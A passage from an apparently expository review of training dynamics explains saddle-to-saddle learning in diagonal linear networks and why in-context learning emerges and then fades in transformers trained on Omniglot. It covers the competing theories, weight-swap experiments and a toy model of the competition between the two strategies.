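The simplest network in which gradient descent alone produces transience is a diagonal linear network. It performs ordinary linear regression, but each coefficient is a product of two weights, $\beta_i = u_i v_i$. A coordinate is active when its coefficient is not zero. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) derives the full course of training for infinitely small steps, in the limit as the initial weights go to zero. Before reaching a global minimum, training can pause only at saddles, where the network fits the data as well as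 it can with its active coordinates.

Their recursive algorithm gives the order in which training visits the saddles and the time it spends at each. It keeps a running total for every coordinate, starting from zero.

1. At the current saddle, compute how strongly the loss pushes each coefficient up or down. This push is the negative gradient, and each running total changes at that rate.
2. Wait until a moving total reaches 1 or −1, its limits. The network then leaves the saddle.
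3. Find the coefficients with the lowest loss, subject to the totals. A coefficient whose total is 1 may be positive or zero, one whose total is −1 may be negative or zero, and all others must be zero.
4. Take the result as the next saddle and repeat until the loss can fall no further.

An inactive coefficient is tiny but grows exponentially when the loss keeps pushing it in one direction, so its running total tracks the logarithm of its size. A total of 1 means the coefficient has grown large enough to matter. In step 3, an active coordinate can return to zero, which is how the network drops a feature.

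A constructed example makes the steps concrete. The target is $x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and have unit variance. A third feature is a noisy copy of their sum:

$$x_3 = 0.9\,\frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}} + \text{independent noise}$$

The noise brings its variance up to 1. Its correlation with each of the other two features is then about 0.64, and its correlation with the target is 0.9.

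At the start, the squared error is 2 and the pushes on the three coefficients are 1, 1 and 1.27. The total for $x_3$ reaches its limit first, at time $1/1.27 = 0.79$, when the other two totals are 0.79. (Time is in units of $\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the initial weights.) The network then moves to the saddle where it uses $x_3$ alone, with a coefficient of 1.27 and a squared error of 0.38.

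At this saddle the push on $x_3$ is zero. The pushes on $x_1$ and $x_2$ have fallen to 0.19, because $x_3$ already accounts for most of what they could explain. Their totals need another 0.21 to reach 1, which takes 1.13 units of time. At time 1.91 all three totals equal 1, so the network can use any combination of non-negative coefficients. The best coefficients are 1, 1 and 0, which reduce the error to zero and remove $x_3$. Unlike the first component in the animal example, $x_3$ has no role in the finished network, so ablating it would change nothing.

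Two active coordinates have replaced one, and the error has fallen from 0.38 to 0. Counting coordinates therefore gives the same order for the two stages as the loss–complexity account, so we can't tell from their order which explanation is right.

Rescaling the features separates the two explanations. If we keep the same three features but double $x_1$ and $x_2$ and make $x_3$ the target, the pushes at the start are 1.27, 1.27 and 1. The network therefore first activates the two doubled features, each with a coefficient of 0.32, which reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.19. Later it drops both and uses $x_3$ alone, with no error. The final solution has one active coordinate instead of two, so by this count it is both simpler and more accurate, and the simplified free energy formula would favour it from the start. Gradient descent reaches it second because the larger features receive a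 larger push.

Pesme and Flammarion report the same kind of decrease in an experiment where the target depends on a single feature and the other features have ten times its variance. The number of active coordinates rises and then falls, while the loss decreases at every step. If complexity is measured by the number of active coordinates, this contradicts the version of "simple before complex" in which complexity never decreases.

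Their worked example has two features. The network first uses only the first feature, with a coefficient of 0.2, then only the second, at 1.6, and finally both, at −0.2 and 2. If the last entry of their data matrix is 0.1, as these saddles require, the summed squared error falls from 0.28 to 0.24, then to 0.024 and finally to zero. The first two solutions each use one feature, but the network begins with the one that explains much less. It later drops that feature and then brings it back with the opposite sign. The feature's running total has to move from 1 to −1, and its coefficient stays at zero in between.

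Two alternatives to counting active coordinates also fail to support the loss–complexity account. The first, the sum of the absolute coefficients, rises at every step of all three examples, including from 0.64 to 1 in the rescaled one, and a prior that favours small weights would penalise it. But the prior affects only the lower-order terms in the free energy formula. The second, the LLC, is undefined at a saddle. At the network's minimum, if the features are linearly independent, it equals half the number of features, whether the solution uses one feature or all of them.

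Two networks can have the same active coefficients and go on to different saddles, because their inactive weights, though all close to zero, differ in size by many orders of magnitude. Those sizes depend on the running total of the gradient on each coordinate since training began. The posterior weight of a region depends on the loss and the volume within it, not on this history, which suggests a deeper difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning.

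Pesme and Flammarion show that the network drops no features if they are nearly uncorrelated and the target's coefficients differ enough in size. It then activates the relevant coordinates one by one, from the largest coefficient to the smallest. The waiting time for each is about one over its coefficient, similar to the dependence on strength in the animal example. *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2022) had earlier described a simplified version of the network in which the set of active coordinates only grows. *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (2025) compares training with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, and also finds that stopping earlier leads to a sparser model.

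The lasso can also lose a feature, but more gradually. In the first constructed example, as the penalty weakens, the coefficient of $x_3$ rises to about 0.75 and then shrinks steadily to zero while the other two grow. The diagonal network, in the limit of tiny initial weights, makes the same change in a single jump. How abruptly a feature disappears is therefore poor evidence about why it disappears.

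### Larger starting weights and nonlinear networks

These proofs describe an extreme case, the limit in which the initial weights shrink to zero. Some of Pesme and Flammarion's experiments start from a scale of $10^{-120}$, far below any used in practice, and their theorem does not establish how small the scale must be for the stages to separate clearly. In their experiments, the match with this limit worsened quickly after each saddle. Outside linear networks, mathematicians have proved saddle-to-saddle learning only in special cases, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* lists proving it for the whole of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

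A nonlinear network can nevertheless lose a feature through its training dynamics. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (2026) analyses equations for a two-layer network trained with SGD on a target that depends on one direction in the input. The first layer aligns with that direction early in training. On some trajectories it stays aligned, while on others the alignment drifts back towards zero, much more slowly than it formed. The paper calls this feature unlearning. The first-layer weights lose the feature, so a later component masking it in the output cannot fully explain the loss.

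## In-context learning that fades in few-shot image classification

The transformers that lose in-context learning (ICL) are too complicated for the exact solutions available for linear networks, so researchers change one feature of the data or the network, train again, and see how the rise and fall of ICL changes. The main source of these comparisons is a set of 2023 experiments by Singh and colleagues. Their task comes from an earlier study of why transformers acquire ICL, and three researchers, including Singh, worked on both.

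### Training past the peak

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Stephanie Chan, Adam Santoro and colleagues, 2022) built the task from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. The network sees eight labelled drawings before the query, and each character keeps its label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight drawings show the query's character, so the network can copy their label. Another three show a second character, so the network can't simply choose the most common label. In the other sequences, all the characters are random, so there is usually no matching label to copy.

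The larger the share of bursty sequences, the more the networks relied on ICL and the less on in-weights learning (IWL). Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, and so did using more varied drawings of each character. The effect of varied drawings surprised the researchers because they make the task harder, but they held back IWL more than ICL. Recurrent networks of the same size never acquired ICL from these data.

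Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained their models for 500,000 steps. By then, some of the less bursty runs had lost in-context learning (ICL), as expected when copying labels from the context can't solve every sequence. The fully bursty runs showed no decline. Singh and colleagues trained models in the fully bursty setting for up to 50 million steps and found that ICL peaked and then faded, even though copying could solve every training sequence.

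Their default network had 12 layers and a width of 64, so it represented each token with 64 numbers. They trained it on 1,600 characters, with 20 drawings of each, and tracked its learning with two of the probes described earlier. The ICL probe shows four drawings of each of two characters, relabelled 0 and 1 at random, and the IWL probe leaves the query's character out of the context. As accuracy on the ICL probe declined, accuracy on the IWL probe slowly rose.

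The network could not have memorised whole sequences, because at 32 sequences per step it trained on at most 1.6 billion of the roughly $10^{27}$ possible ones. But each character appeared as the query about a million times, so the network had many chances to learn its label.

The choice of probe affects when the fading seems to begin. In some shorter runs with 12,800 classes and a fixed, pre-trained image encoder, accuracy on a probe with swapped labels had already risen above 50% and was declining, while accuracy on the ICL probe had not yet started to fall. With 1,600 classes, accuracy on the swapped labels never reached 50%, so even when ICL was strongest, the network usually gave the stored label when it conflicted with the one in context. Another probe, which places the right label next to the wrong character, gave an early hint that the final strategy is the hybrid CIWL and not pure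 IWL.

### What delays the fading

Singh and colleagues varied the data and the network, with two random starting points for each experiment.

| Change | Peak of ICL | Decline afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | no consistent trend | about the same |
| Greater width | higher | slower |
| More classes | higher | slower |
| More drawings per class (10 to 20) | higher | faster |
| Class frequencies follow a power law, exponent 1 | much later | slower |
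| Class frequencies follow a power law, exponent 2 | ICL never appears | none |

More data therefore helps only if it adds classes. To confirm this, Singh and colleagues compared 12,800 classes of 20 drawings each with 1,600 classes of 160 each, so both datasets had 256,000 images. ICL peaked higher and declined more slowly with more classes. They suggest this is because each class appears less often.

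The power-law results fit that explanation. The frequency of a class in these data is proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$, where $r$ is its rank. With $\alpha = 1$ and 1,600 classes, the most common class makes up about 13% of the data, and the rarest appears an eighth as often as it would if all classes were equally common, so most classes are slow to memorise. With $\alpha = 2$, the ten most common classes make up about 94% of the data, so the network can do well by memorising a few labels.

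Stephanie Chan and colleagues had found that with a Zipf exponent of 1, the same network could use in-weights learning (IWL) for common classes and in-context learning (ICL) for new ones. The longer training runs suggest that this coexistence may be temporary.

Singh and colleagues also found the effect when they replaced the drawings with token vectors from the LLaMA language models, grouped into 3,200 classes of five. ICL was more fragile with these inputs, and from some starting weights it never appeared. When it did appear, it always faded, and sooner than with drawings.

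Singh and colleagues suspect that ICL fades more slowly in wider networks because ICL and IWL compete for room in the residual stream, the running set of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. A wider network has more room. But greater width might also make ICL work better, so they trained other networks on data that only one of the two strategies could solve. Extra width consistently improved IWL but not ICL. A network that memorises better should, if anything, lose ICL sooner, so the slower decline in wide networks is reasonable evidence of competition for space.

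### Penalising large weights

L2 regularisation adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which discourages large weights. Singh and colleagues found that increasing $\lambda$ up to 0.0001 slowed the decline of ICL until no decline was visible during their runs. In some of these runs, IWL appeared briefly and then faded instead. Above 0.0001, ICL faded again, but IWL didn't replace it, which suggests that the penalty was too strong for the network to learn the task properly.

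They concluded that ICL is the lower-norm solution, meaning that its squared weights have a smaller sum. This is plausible because ICL can use one copying rule for every class, while IWL needs a separate association for each. They also note that the fading is in a sense the reverse of grokking, in which a network moves from a memorised solution to a general one late in training.

A small difference in norm could be enough to preserve ICL. With the penalty included, ICL has the lower total loss whenever

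$$\lambda\left(\lVert w_{\text{IWL}}\rVert^2 - \lVert w_{\text{ICL}}\rVert^2\right) > L_{\text{ICL}} - L_{\text{IWL}}$$

Both strategies solve the task almost perfectly, so the right-hand side is small and a weak penalty can outweigh it. If ICL has the lower norm, descent on the penalised loss can therefore keep it even if training does not favour a low local learning coefficient. The norm and the coefficient are different measures, so the result supports the loss–complexity account only indirectly.

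The effect of weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, also depends on which weights it acts on. Singh and colleagues applied it to one part of the network at a time. ICL lasted longer when they applied it to the image encoder or to the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that process each token separately between attention layers. Applying it only to the attention layers did not stop the fading. Earlier research had found that transformers store associations in their MLPs, so weight decay probably prolongs ICL by interfering with memorisation.

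The learning-rate schedule in these runs could support the loss–complexity account. The learning rate peaked at step 4,000 and then fell with the inverse square root of the number of steps, so by step 50 million it was less than a hundredth of its maximum. In the theory that treats gradient descent as a sampler, such a fall shifts the balance between loss and complexity in the direction the account requires. But the networks were trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that the theory does not cover, and because the runs shared this schedule, we can't tell from them whether it contributed to the fading.

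### A race between two circuits

These experiments don't explain why ICL appears first, or why IWL eventually replaces it when both can solve the task. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) explains both with a model in which the network learns the two strategies at different speeds.

Their task replaces the drawings with $K$ random vectors, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. The context contains $N$ labelled vectors, usually 100, and one of them matches the query. They trained a transformer with one attention layer followed by an MLP, and analysed a simpler model based on two assumptions. The first is that the attention head performs ICL and the MLP performs IWL independently, and that the network adds their outputs. The second is that two numbers describe the head: $\beta$, which sets how strongly it favours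 a matching vector, and $w$, which sets how much the copied label counts. The probability of the label +1 is then

$$P(+1) = \sigma\left(\phi(x) + w\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j \ell_j\right), \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_j\cdot x}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\, x_k\cdot x}}$$

Here $x$ is the query, $\phi(x)$ is the MLP's output, $\ell_j$ is the label of the context vector $x_j$, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns a score into a probability. Early in training, gradient descent follows

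$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}$$

The factor $c_1$ is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. It starts at one half and falls as the MLP memorises. The factor $c_2$ also depends on the MLP and lies between 0 and 1. As in the two-layer linear network, growth in each number speeds up growth in the other, so ICL stays weak for a long time and then appears abruptly. Memorising slows this growth, because correct predictions leave less error to learn from. Until ICL has formed, it has almost no effect on memorising.

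If $w$ starts at zero and $\beta$ at a small value $\beta_0$, ICL forms at the time $t$ when

$$2\int_0^t c_1(t')\,dt' \approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0}$$

If the MLP memorises everything first, the integral never reaches the required value and ICL never forms. Nguyen and Reddy trained MLPs separately and found that the integral's final value grows roughly as $K^{0.7}$. The number of vectors above which ICL forms before the MLP memorises them all should therefore grow as $N^{1/0.7}$, or about $N^{1.43}$. For contexts of 100 vectors, the threshold is around 10,000. The MLP still has enough capacity to memorise datasets of that size, so ICL forms there because it is learned faster.

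Once ICL has formed, the loss is so small that memorising slows down dramatically, but it continues. Nguyen and Reddy then add an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$ on $w$:

$$L \approx c_3 e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda w^2}{2}$$

The factor $c_3$ starts near 1 and falls towards zero as the MLP memorises. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w e^w = c_3/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the best value of $w$ is 5.2 when $c_3 = 1$, 1.7 when $c_3 = 0.01$, and 0.01 when $c_3 = 0.00001$. ICL fades because a large $w$ reduces the loss less as the MLP memorises the labels, while the penalty on $w$ stays the same.

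Nguyen and Reddy tested six predictions on the full transformer:

- The threshold for ICL grew as $N^{1.41}$, very close to the predicted exponent.
- The median time to acquire ICL grew in proportion to the length of the context.
- Some runs took far longer than others, because the time depends exponentially on $\beta_0$.
- Near the threshold, runs either acquired ICL fairly early or never did, with few cases in between.
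- ICL failed more often when every context contained exactly 50 labels of each kind. Random imbalances normally give a small push towards copying, and without them the starting point is a saddle from which $w$ can move either way.
- In runs where ICL faded, the losses on the two probes were related as the theory predicts. While ICL is strong, for example, the IWL loss should be about $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln L_{\text{ICL}}$.

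Only the last of these concerns fading, which the theory explains less well. In the theory, $w$ keeps growing without a penalty, and ICL never disappears. The full transformer also lost ICL only when the penalty on its attention head was heavier than the one on its MLP. Singh and colleagues saw ICL fade with no penalty at all, and in their networks a penalty on every weight preserved it. Nguyen and Reddy reply that in larger networks it is hard to separate one penalty's effects on different circuits. That may explain why penalizing every weight preserved ICL, but not why ICL faded without a penalty. Nguyen and Reddy also assume that the two circuits are independent, which conflicts with the evidence from wide networks that they compete for space.

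The explanation of how ICL arises has held up better. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also reports a threshold set by speed. More diverse data slows memorisation, while the general circuit takes about the same time to form. The paper adds a second threshold to explain why the outcome sometimes looks as if it depends on limited capacity rather than on which of the two develops first.

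### Enough examples to memorise

A second model explains the change by accuracy instead of speed. Bryan Chan, Xinyi Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, combine two predictors:

$$f(\tilde{x}) = \alpha(\tilde{x})\,g(x) + \left(1-\alpha(\tilde{x})\right)h(\tilde{x})$$

The memorising predictor $g$ is a table with a separate entry for each query $x$. The copying predictor $h$ averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to items that resemble the query. The gate $\alpha$ sets the weight on each predictor for the whole input $\tilde{x}$, the query together with its context. Bryan Chan and colleagues prove that suitable gradient-based training drives the average loss towards that of the best choice, so the gate comes to give more weight to whichever predictor has had the lower total loss on that kind of input.

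The table improves with experience. With $C$ possible labels, after $N_x$ examples of a query its loss exceeds the best achievable by at most about

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\,\frac{\ln N_x}{N_x}$$

The copying predictor has a minimum error that more data can't remove. In the model, a matching item can receive at most $e^{2\sqrt{B}}$ times the weight of a non-matching one, where $B$ limits how sharply attention can focus. If $k$ of the $L$ labels in the context are wrong for the query, the loss is at least

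$$\frac{k(1-\epsilon C)}{k + (L-k)\,e^{2\sqrt{B}}} + \epsilon(C-1)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small probability that the predictor gives to every label.

In the Omniglot task, the context has eight items, three of which match the query. With ten possible labels, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the copying loss is then at least 0.19. If the labels contain no noise, the bound on the memorising loss is 1.04 after 10 examples, 0.21 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000. Ignoring the smaller terms, memorising is certain to be better after a little over 100 examples. A class that appears a hundredth as often takes a hundred times as long to reach that number, so ICL should last longest on rare classes.

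This explanation depends on the limit $B$. If attention could focus without limit, the minimum copying loss in the example would fall to 0.009 and ICL would have almost no disadvantage. Singh and colleagues had similarly suggested that IWL eventually succeeds because attention always puts some weight on items that do not match. Bryan Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not resolve the case in which both strategies could in principle perform equally well. The theory also omits the time needed to learn the copying predictor, so it does little to explain why a real network acquires ICL so early.

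Their tests used small transformers and ten synthetic classes, five of which supplied 90% of the examples. To measure how accurate each strategy could be, they trained one network on data where only memorising worked and another on data where the context always contained a matching example to copy from. As they increased the training set from 64 examples to about a million, the main network lost ICL at around the size where memorising became as accurate as copying, and it lost ICL sooner on the common classes. When they added so much noise to the inputs that memorising never became as accurate as copying, ICL persisted.

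These results compare networks trained on different amounts of data rather than following one network through training. On Omniglot, however, Bryan Chan and colleagues also found that ICL on rare classes appeared and then faded with more training steps.

One Omniglot result contradicts the model. With very noisy images, memorising never became more accurate than copying, yet the transformer still lost in-context learning as the dataset grew. The paper calls this its most surprising case. Relative accuracy therefore can't be the only cause of fading, even in the paper's own experiments.

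Bryan Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model, Gemini Nano 1, on eight questions about where particular people live. Before fine-tuning, the model always gave the city stated in the prompt, even an invented one. Afterwards, it sometimes gave the city it had memorised instead. They take this as a sign that in-context learning can be transient in real language models, but they tested only facts the model had just been trained to memorise, so the result doesn't show a general loss of in-context learning.

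### A replication with a single attention layer

*Softmax ≥ Linear* reproduced the fading with a different task and a much smaller network. Each context contains 30 points on a sphere, each labelled by the closest of five reference directions. The network has one attention layer followed by an MLP. It trained on only $m$ fixed sets of directions so that it could memorise them, and the ICL probe used new sets.

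With $m = 2$, the network memorised almost immediately. With 4, 8 or 16 sets, ICL appeared and then faded, and with 512 or 2,048 it was more persistent. This closely parallels the dependence on the number of classes in Omniglot. Two of the replication's three authors, Saxe and Singh, also worked on the 2023 experiments, so it is not fully independent.

The network was also small enough for its weights to be inspected directly. At the peak of ICL, they resembled the paper's hand-derived solution, in which attention compares the query with each labelled point, but by the end of training they no longer did. This is better evidence that the mechanism changed than a fall in probe accuracy, although the final weights are hard to interpret because the MLP may combine with the attention layer in unknown ways.

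## The shared circuits behind fading in-context learning

The rate-based and accuracy-based models treat in-context learning (ICL) and memorisation as separate predictors that compete. In 2025, Singh and colleagues analysed a small transformer that reproduces the fading and found that its early and late strategies share many components. They call this relationship "coopetition", a game theory term for cooperation between rivals. The later strategy helps ICL form and then displaces it.

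### A network small enough to take apart

Their transformer has two layers of eight attention heads, a width of 64 and no MLPs. They flipped and rotated the Omniglot characters to obtain more classes, then trained on 12,800 of them with 20 drawings each. Every training sequence contains two labelled drawings, one of which shows the same character as the query that follows. As in the 2023 experiments, the model can solve the task either by copying the label from the sequence or by memorising it.

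They track the competing strategies with three of the probes described earlier: replaced labels (the ICL probe), the right label next to the wrong character (the CIWL probe, for context-constrained in-weights learning) and swapped labels (the Flip probe). Scoring for all three considers only the two labels in the context. A Flip score of 1 means ICL determines the output, and 0 means CIWL does. A score of 0.5 can mean the two are balanced, but an untrained network also scores 0.5 by guessing, so researchers have to read Flip alongside the other probes.

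In the main run, the Flip score rose above 0.5 early in training and later fell to 0. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, so the change was gradual. Different starting weights shifted the timing of this change but not its general course, and reordering the data made almost no difference.

Singh and colleagues also trained a network for 16 times as long and scored it on all 12,800 labels. When the right label was missing from the context, the network still answered only 0.08% of sequences correctly, compared with 0.008% for guessing. The final strategy was therefore CIWL, with almost no pure in-weights learning.

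### How CIWL finds the label

By the end of training, the second-layer heads attend from the query to the label that the query's character had in training, regardless of which drawing now accompanies that label, and copy the label to the output. Singh and colleagues tested the copying step by keeping one second-layer head active at a time and setting its attention to each label by hand. The network's answers followed the attention almost perfectly.

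No single head does this perfectly, and on average a head puts about 80% of its attention on the right label. Sharpening one head's attention improves its output when the other heads are off, but often makes the full network worse. Singh and colleagues suspect that the eight heads store the 12,800 associations in overlapping form, though they call their evidence preliminary.

The first-layer heads have almost no direct effect on the output. Blocking that effect lowers accuracy on the CIWL probe only from 98.7% to 98.5%. Their indirect effect, through the second layer, is much larger. To measure it, Singh and colleagues removed the first layer's contribution to the queries, keys and values in turn. An attention head computes these three vectors from its input. The query comes from the token receiving information and encodes what to look for. Each token the head can attend to supplies a key,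 which the head compares with the query to determine where to attend, and a value, which is the information the head moves.

| First-layer contribution removed from | Accuracy on the CIWL probe |
|---|---|
| nothing | 98.7% |
| second-layer query vectors | 95.4% |
| second-layer values | 59.3% |
| second-layer keys | 57.5% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so CIWL nearly fails when the first layer can't influence the keys or the values. This is puzzling, because CIWL doesn't need two layers. Singh and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on the same data, and it learned CIWL just as well but never acquired ICL.

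### The second layer stays and the first layer changes

Singh and colleagues attribute the dependence to how the two strategies share the second layer. In the earlier example of swapped labels, the input is X 24, Y 23, X, but training had paired X with 23 and Y with 24.

| Step | ICL | CIWL |
|---|---|---|
| A first-layer head at a label attends to | the drawing before it | the label itself |
| What it adds at 24 | X | a typical Y |
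| What it adds at 23 | Y | a typical X |
| The second-layer head looks for X and copies | 24 | 23 |

In both ICL and CIWL, the second-layer head attends to a label token carrying information that resembles the query, and copies that label. In ICL, that information comes from the neighbouring drawing, through a previous-token head in the first layer. In CIWL, it comes from the label itself, so the network must have learned in training what that label's character looks like.

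The attention patterns show that the first-layer heads switch from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. Singh and colleagues believe that the heads then learn to turn each label into a typical image of its class, but they couldn't verify this directly.

Weight swaps between checkpoints provide the causal evidence. In the first set, Singh and colleagues replaced each checkpoint's second layer and output weights with those from the end of training. After the initial plateau, the swap hardly changed the scores on any of the probes, and ICL still rose and fell as before. A second layer from a network that no longer uses ICL can therefore perform ICL when paired with an earlier first layer.

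The second set of swaps fixed the first half of the network (the embeddings and first layer) at one checkpoint and took the second half from later checkpoints. The behaviour stayed as it was at the first half's checkpoint, however late the second half's checkpoint was. The switch from ICL to CIWL must therefore come from changes in the first half. The second layer's weights may also have changed during this time, but this had little effect on the probe results.

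Training therefore dismantles only part of the circuit behind ICL. The previous-token heads take on another function, while the induction heads keep theirs and become part of CIWL. Which strategy is simpler depends on the measure. ICL, which appears first, is more complex in terms of depth, because an attention-only network needs two layers for it and one for CIWL. But CIWL requires the network to store an association for every class, while ICL requires none.

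### ICL forms more easily when CIWL is possible

These swaps explain how the network changes strategy but not why it acquires ICL at all. Singh and colleagues tested whether ICL is easy to learn by training a network on "ICL-only" data, in which the labels change at random from one context to the next, so memorising is useless. The network learned very slowly. Its loss got stuck near log 2 (about 0.69), which they identify as the loss from guessing between the two labels in the context. ICL had appeared quickly on the standard data, so the network learns ICL faster when another strategy is also available.

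A likely reason is that neither half of the circuit is useful until the other works. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) describes this dependence. A previous-token head doesn't reduce the loss until a later head can find the matching token, and finding that token doesn't help until an earlier head has put useful information there. Training on data that also allow CIWL can build the second half without the first already in place.

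Singh and colleagues tested this by transplanting weights. They took the second-layer and output weights from the end of the standard run, held them fixed in a new network, and trained the rest of that network on ICL-only data, and it learned ICL quickly.

But the transplanted layer had once been part of an ICL circuit and might have kept something from it. Singh and colleagues therefore trained another network on "CIWL-only" data, in which the right label always accompanies the wrong character, so ICL can't work. Second-layer weights from this run also enabled ICL if they came from checkpoints between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences. Earlier and later weights didn't, and this control shows that not every trained second layer is enough. Singh and colleagues suggest that the late weights are too specialised for CIWL.

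The final second layer of the standard run can still support ICL, but that of the CIWL-only run cannot, so the late weights of the two runs differ even though both networks use CIWL. Early ICL may have had a lasting effect on the standard network. The training data could also explain the difference, since only the standard data rewarded ICL.

The two runs also differ in timing. ICL was already present in the standard run at about 3 million sequences, well before a second layer trained only for CIWL becomes usable. The second layer may develop sooner on standard data because both strategies improve it.

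In a third experiment, Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from the CIWL-only run and continued training them on standard data. ICL appeared and then faded when training continued from early checkpoints, but it never appeared from later ones, in which CIWL had fully formed. ICL therefore has to form before CIWL is complete. Results with fewer classes fit this. With 1,600 classes, ICL never became dominant, as in 2023, and with only five drawings of each it didn't appear at all. Singh and colleagues think that CIWL forms too quickly in these cases.

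They also ruled out two other explanations, the first being that the network has to pass through ICL to reach CIWL. When they prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training, ICL never formed, but CIWL developed on almost the same schedule. CIWL therefore helps ICL develop much more than ICL helps CIWL.

The second possibility is that the random starting weights happen to contain most of an ICL circuit already. In the main run, three first-layer heads provided the previous-token attention, and disabling them at the peak of ICL reduced accuracy on the ICL probe to chance. Singh and colleagues then retrained the network from the same starting weights with these three heads disabled from the beginning. ICL still appeared, only slightly later, so its emergence doesn't depend on a few heads with favorable starting weights.

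### A toy model of the race

Singh and colleagues then built a minimal model in which gradient descent learns four vectors, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The vectors with asterisks are fixed targets.

$$L = \left(\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu_1\right)\lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means the outer product, the array of all products formed by taking one entry from each vector. An outer product of three vectors is close to its target only when all three have suitable values, just as a circuit works only when all its parts are in place.

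- The first squared term is the error of ICL. The vector $a$ stands for the first-layer part that only ICL uses, while $b$ and $c$ stand for the shared second layer.
- The second squared term is the error of CIWL, which combines the same $b$ and $c$ with its own first-layer part, $d$.
- Multiplying the two errors makes the strategies alternatives. If $\mu_1$ is zero, perfecting either one brings the product to zero. If $\mu_1$ is positive, only perfecting CIWL does.
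- The last term penalises the network for having both $a$ and $d$, which represents the competition for the first layer. The constant $\alpha$ sets its strength.

In the main simulation, $a$, $b$ and $c$ have 20 entries each and $d$ has 160, which makes $d$ slower to learn. Both $\mu_1$ and $\alpha$ are 0.1. The ICL error drops quickly, then rises as $a$ returns to zero. Most of the 12 simulated runs followed this general pattern, though some never left the initial plateau.

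A reduced version shows why. Hold $b$ and $c$ at their targets, scale every target to size 1, and let $a = xa^*$ and $d = yd^*$. The loss becomes

$$L(x,y) = \left((1-x)^2 + \mu_1\right)(1-y)^2 + \alpha x^2y^2$$

The loss is 1.1 when neither strategy has been learned ($x = y = 0$). Learning ICL alone ($x = 1$, $y = 0$) reduces it to 0.1. The derivative with respect to $y$ is then −0.2, compared with −2.2 at the start, so CIWL keeps growing, but more slowly. As $y$ grows, the competition term penalizes a large $x$ more, and $x$ begins to shrink. Descent ends at $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, where the loss is zero. The loss falls throughout, including while ICL fades.

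When $\mu_1$ is zero, the loss is zero once ICL is learned, so nothing pushes $d$ to grow. The competition term also removes whatever part of $d$ has formed, so ICL, the faster strategy, persists. The full simulations with $\mu_1 = 0$ gave the same result.

In this second case, the loss–complexity account does not favor either strategy, because both solutions have zero loss and the same local learning coefficient (LLC). The model has 220 parameters. At either solution, the only flat directions are the two that rescale the three active vectors against one another, so the LLC is 218/2, or 109. The leading terms of the free energy are therefore equal, and which strategy persists depends on which forms first.

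The toy model is weak evidence about the transformer, however, because Singh and colleagues designed it from their intuitions rather than deriving it from the network's equations. They built in the sharing, the competition, the difference in speed and CIWL's final advantage, so it is no surprise that ICL fades in the model.

In the simulation, the error of CIWL unexpectedly rises for a short time around step 5,000, when ICL has almost formed, before falling again. Singh and colleagues then checked the transformer's loss on the CIWL probe and found a similar bump. They don't fully understand it, but suspect that competition from the newly formed ICL briefly sets CIWL back.

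### Identical images make ICL last

The toy model also predicts that ICL will persist if it is faster to learn than CIWL and eventually becomes just as accurate. Singh and colleagues could test this prediction on real networks.

They reasoned that ICL is less accurate because its comparison is harder. ICL must match the query to a different drawing of the same character, which varies between sequences, while CIWL matches the query to a fixed label. To make ICL's comparison easier, they used the same drawing for the query and the matching item in the context. Each character still had 20 drawings, so memorising became no easier.

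With identical images, the Flip score of the two-layer network rose to 1 and stayed there. Singh and colleagues repeated the test with a 12-layer network from the 2023 experiments, in which three of the eight context drawings were copies of the query. ICL showed no sign of declining over about 400 million sequences. This result is less conclusive because ICL had not completely faded in the comparison run either.

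The small-network result supports the view that ICL fades because it remains slightly less accurate. But exact copies of an image in the context may also make ICL easier to learn. Bratulić and colleagues argue that they simplify the comparison enough for previous-token heads to form sooner. They trained GPT-2, a standard transformer design, from scratch on Omniglot and found that exact copies made ICL stronger and less transient. A single copy in the context was enough for ICL to emerge. On three more complex image datasets, ICL didn't appear without copies.

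Using identical images therefore changes both how quickly the network learns ICL and ICL's final accuracy, and the test can't fully separate the two effects. A difference in speed explains why ICL appears where it previously didn't better than it explains why ICL would last. In the toy model, as long as $\mu_1$ is positive, the lowest loss requires $a$ to be zero, however quickly the network learned it.

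### Later tests and the limits of a small network

Other experiments confirm that the outcome depends on how quickly the network can memorise. In 20% of sequences, Bratulić and colleagues gave the query a random wrong label and also changed its matching labels in the context. This slowed memorisation, and ICL then appeared with as few as 200 characters, where it had been absent before.

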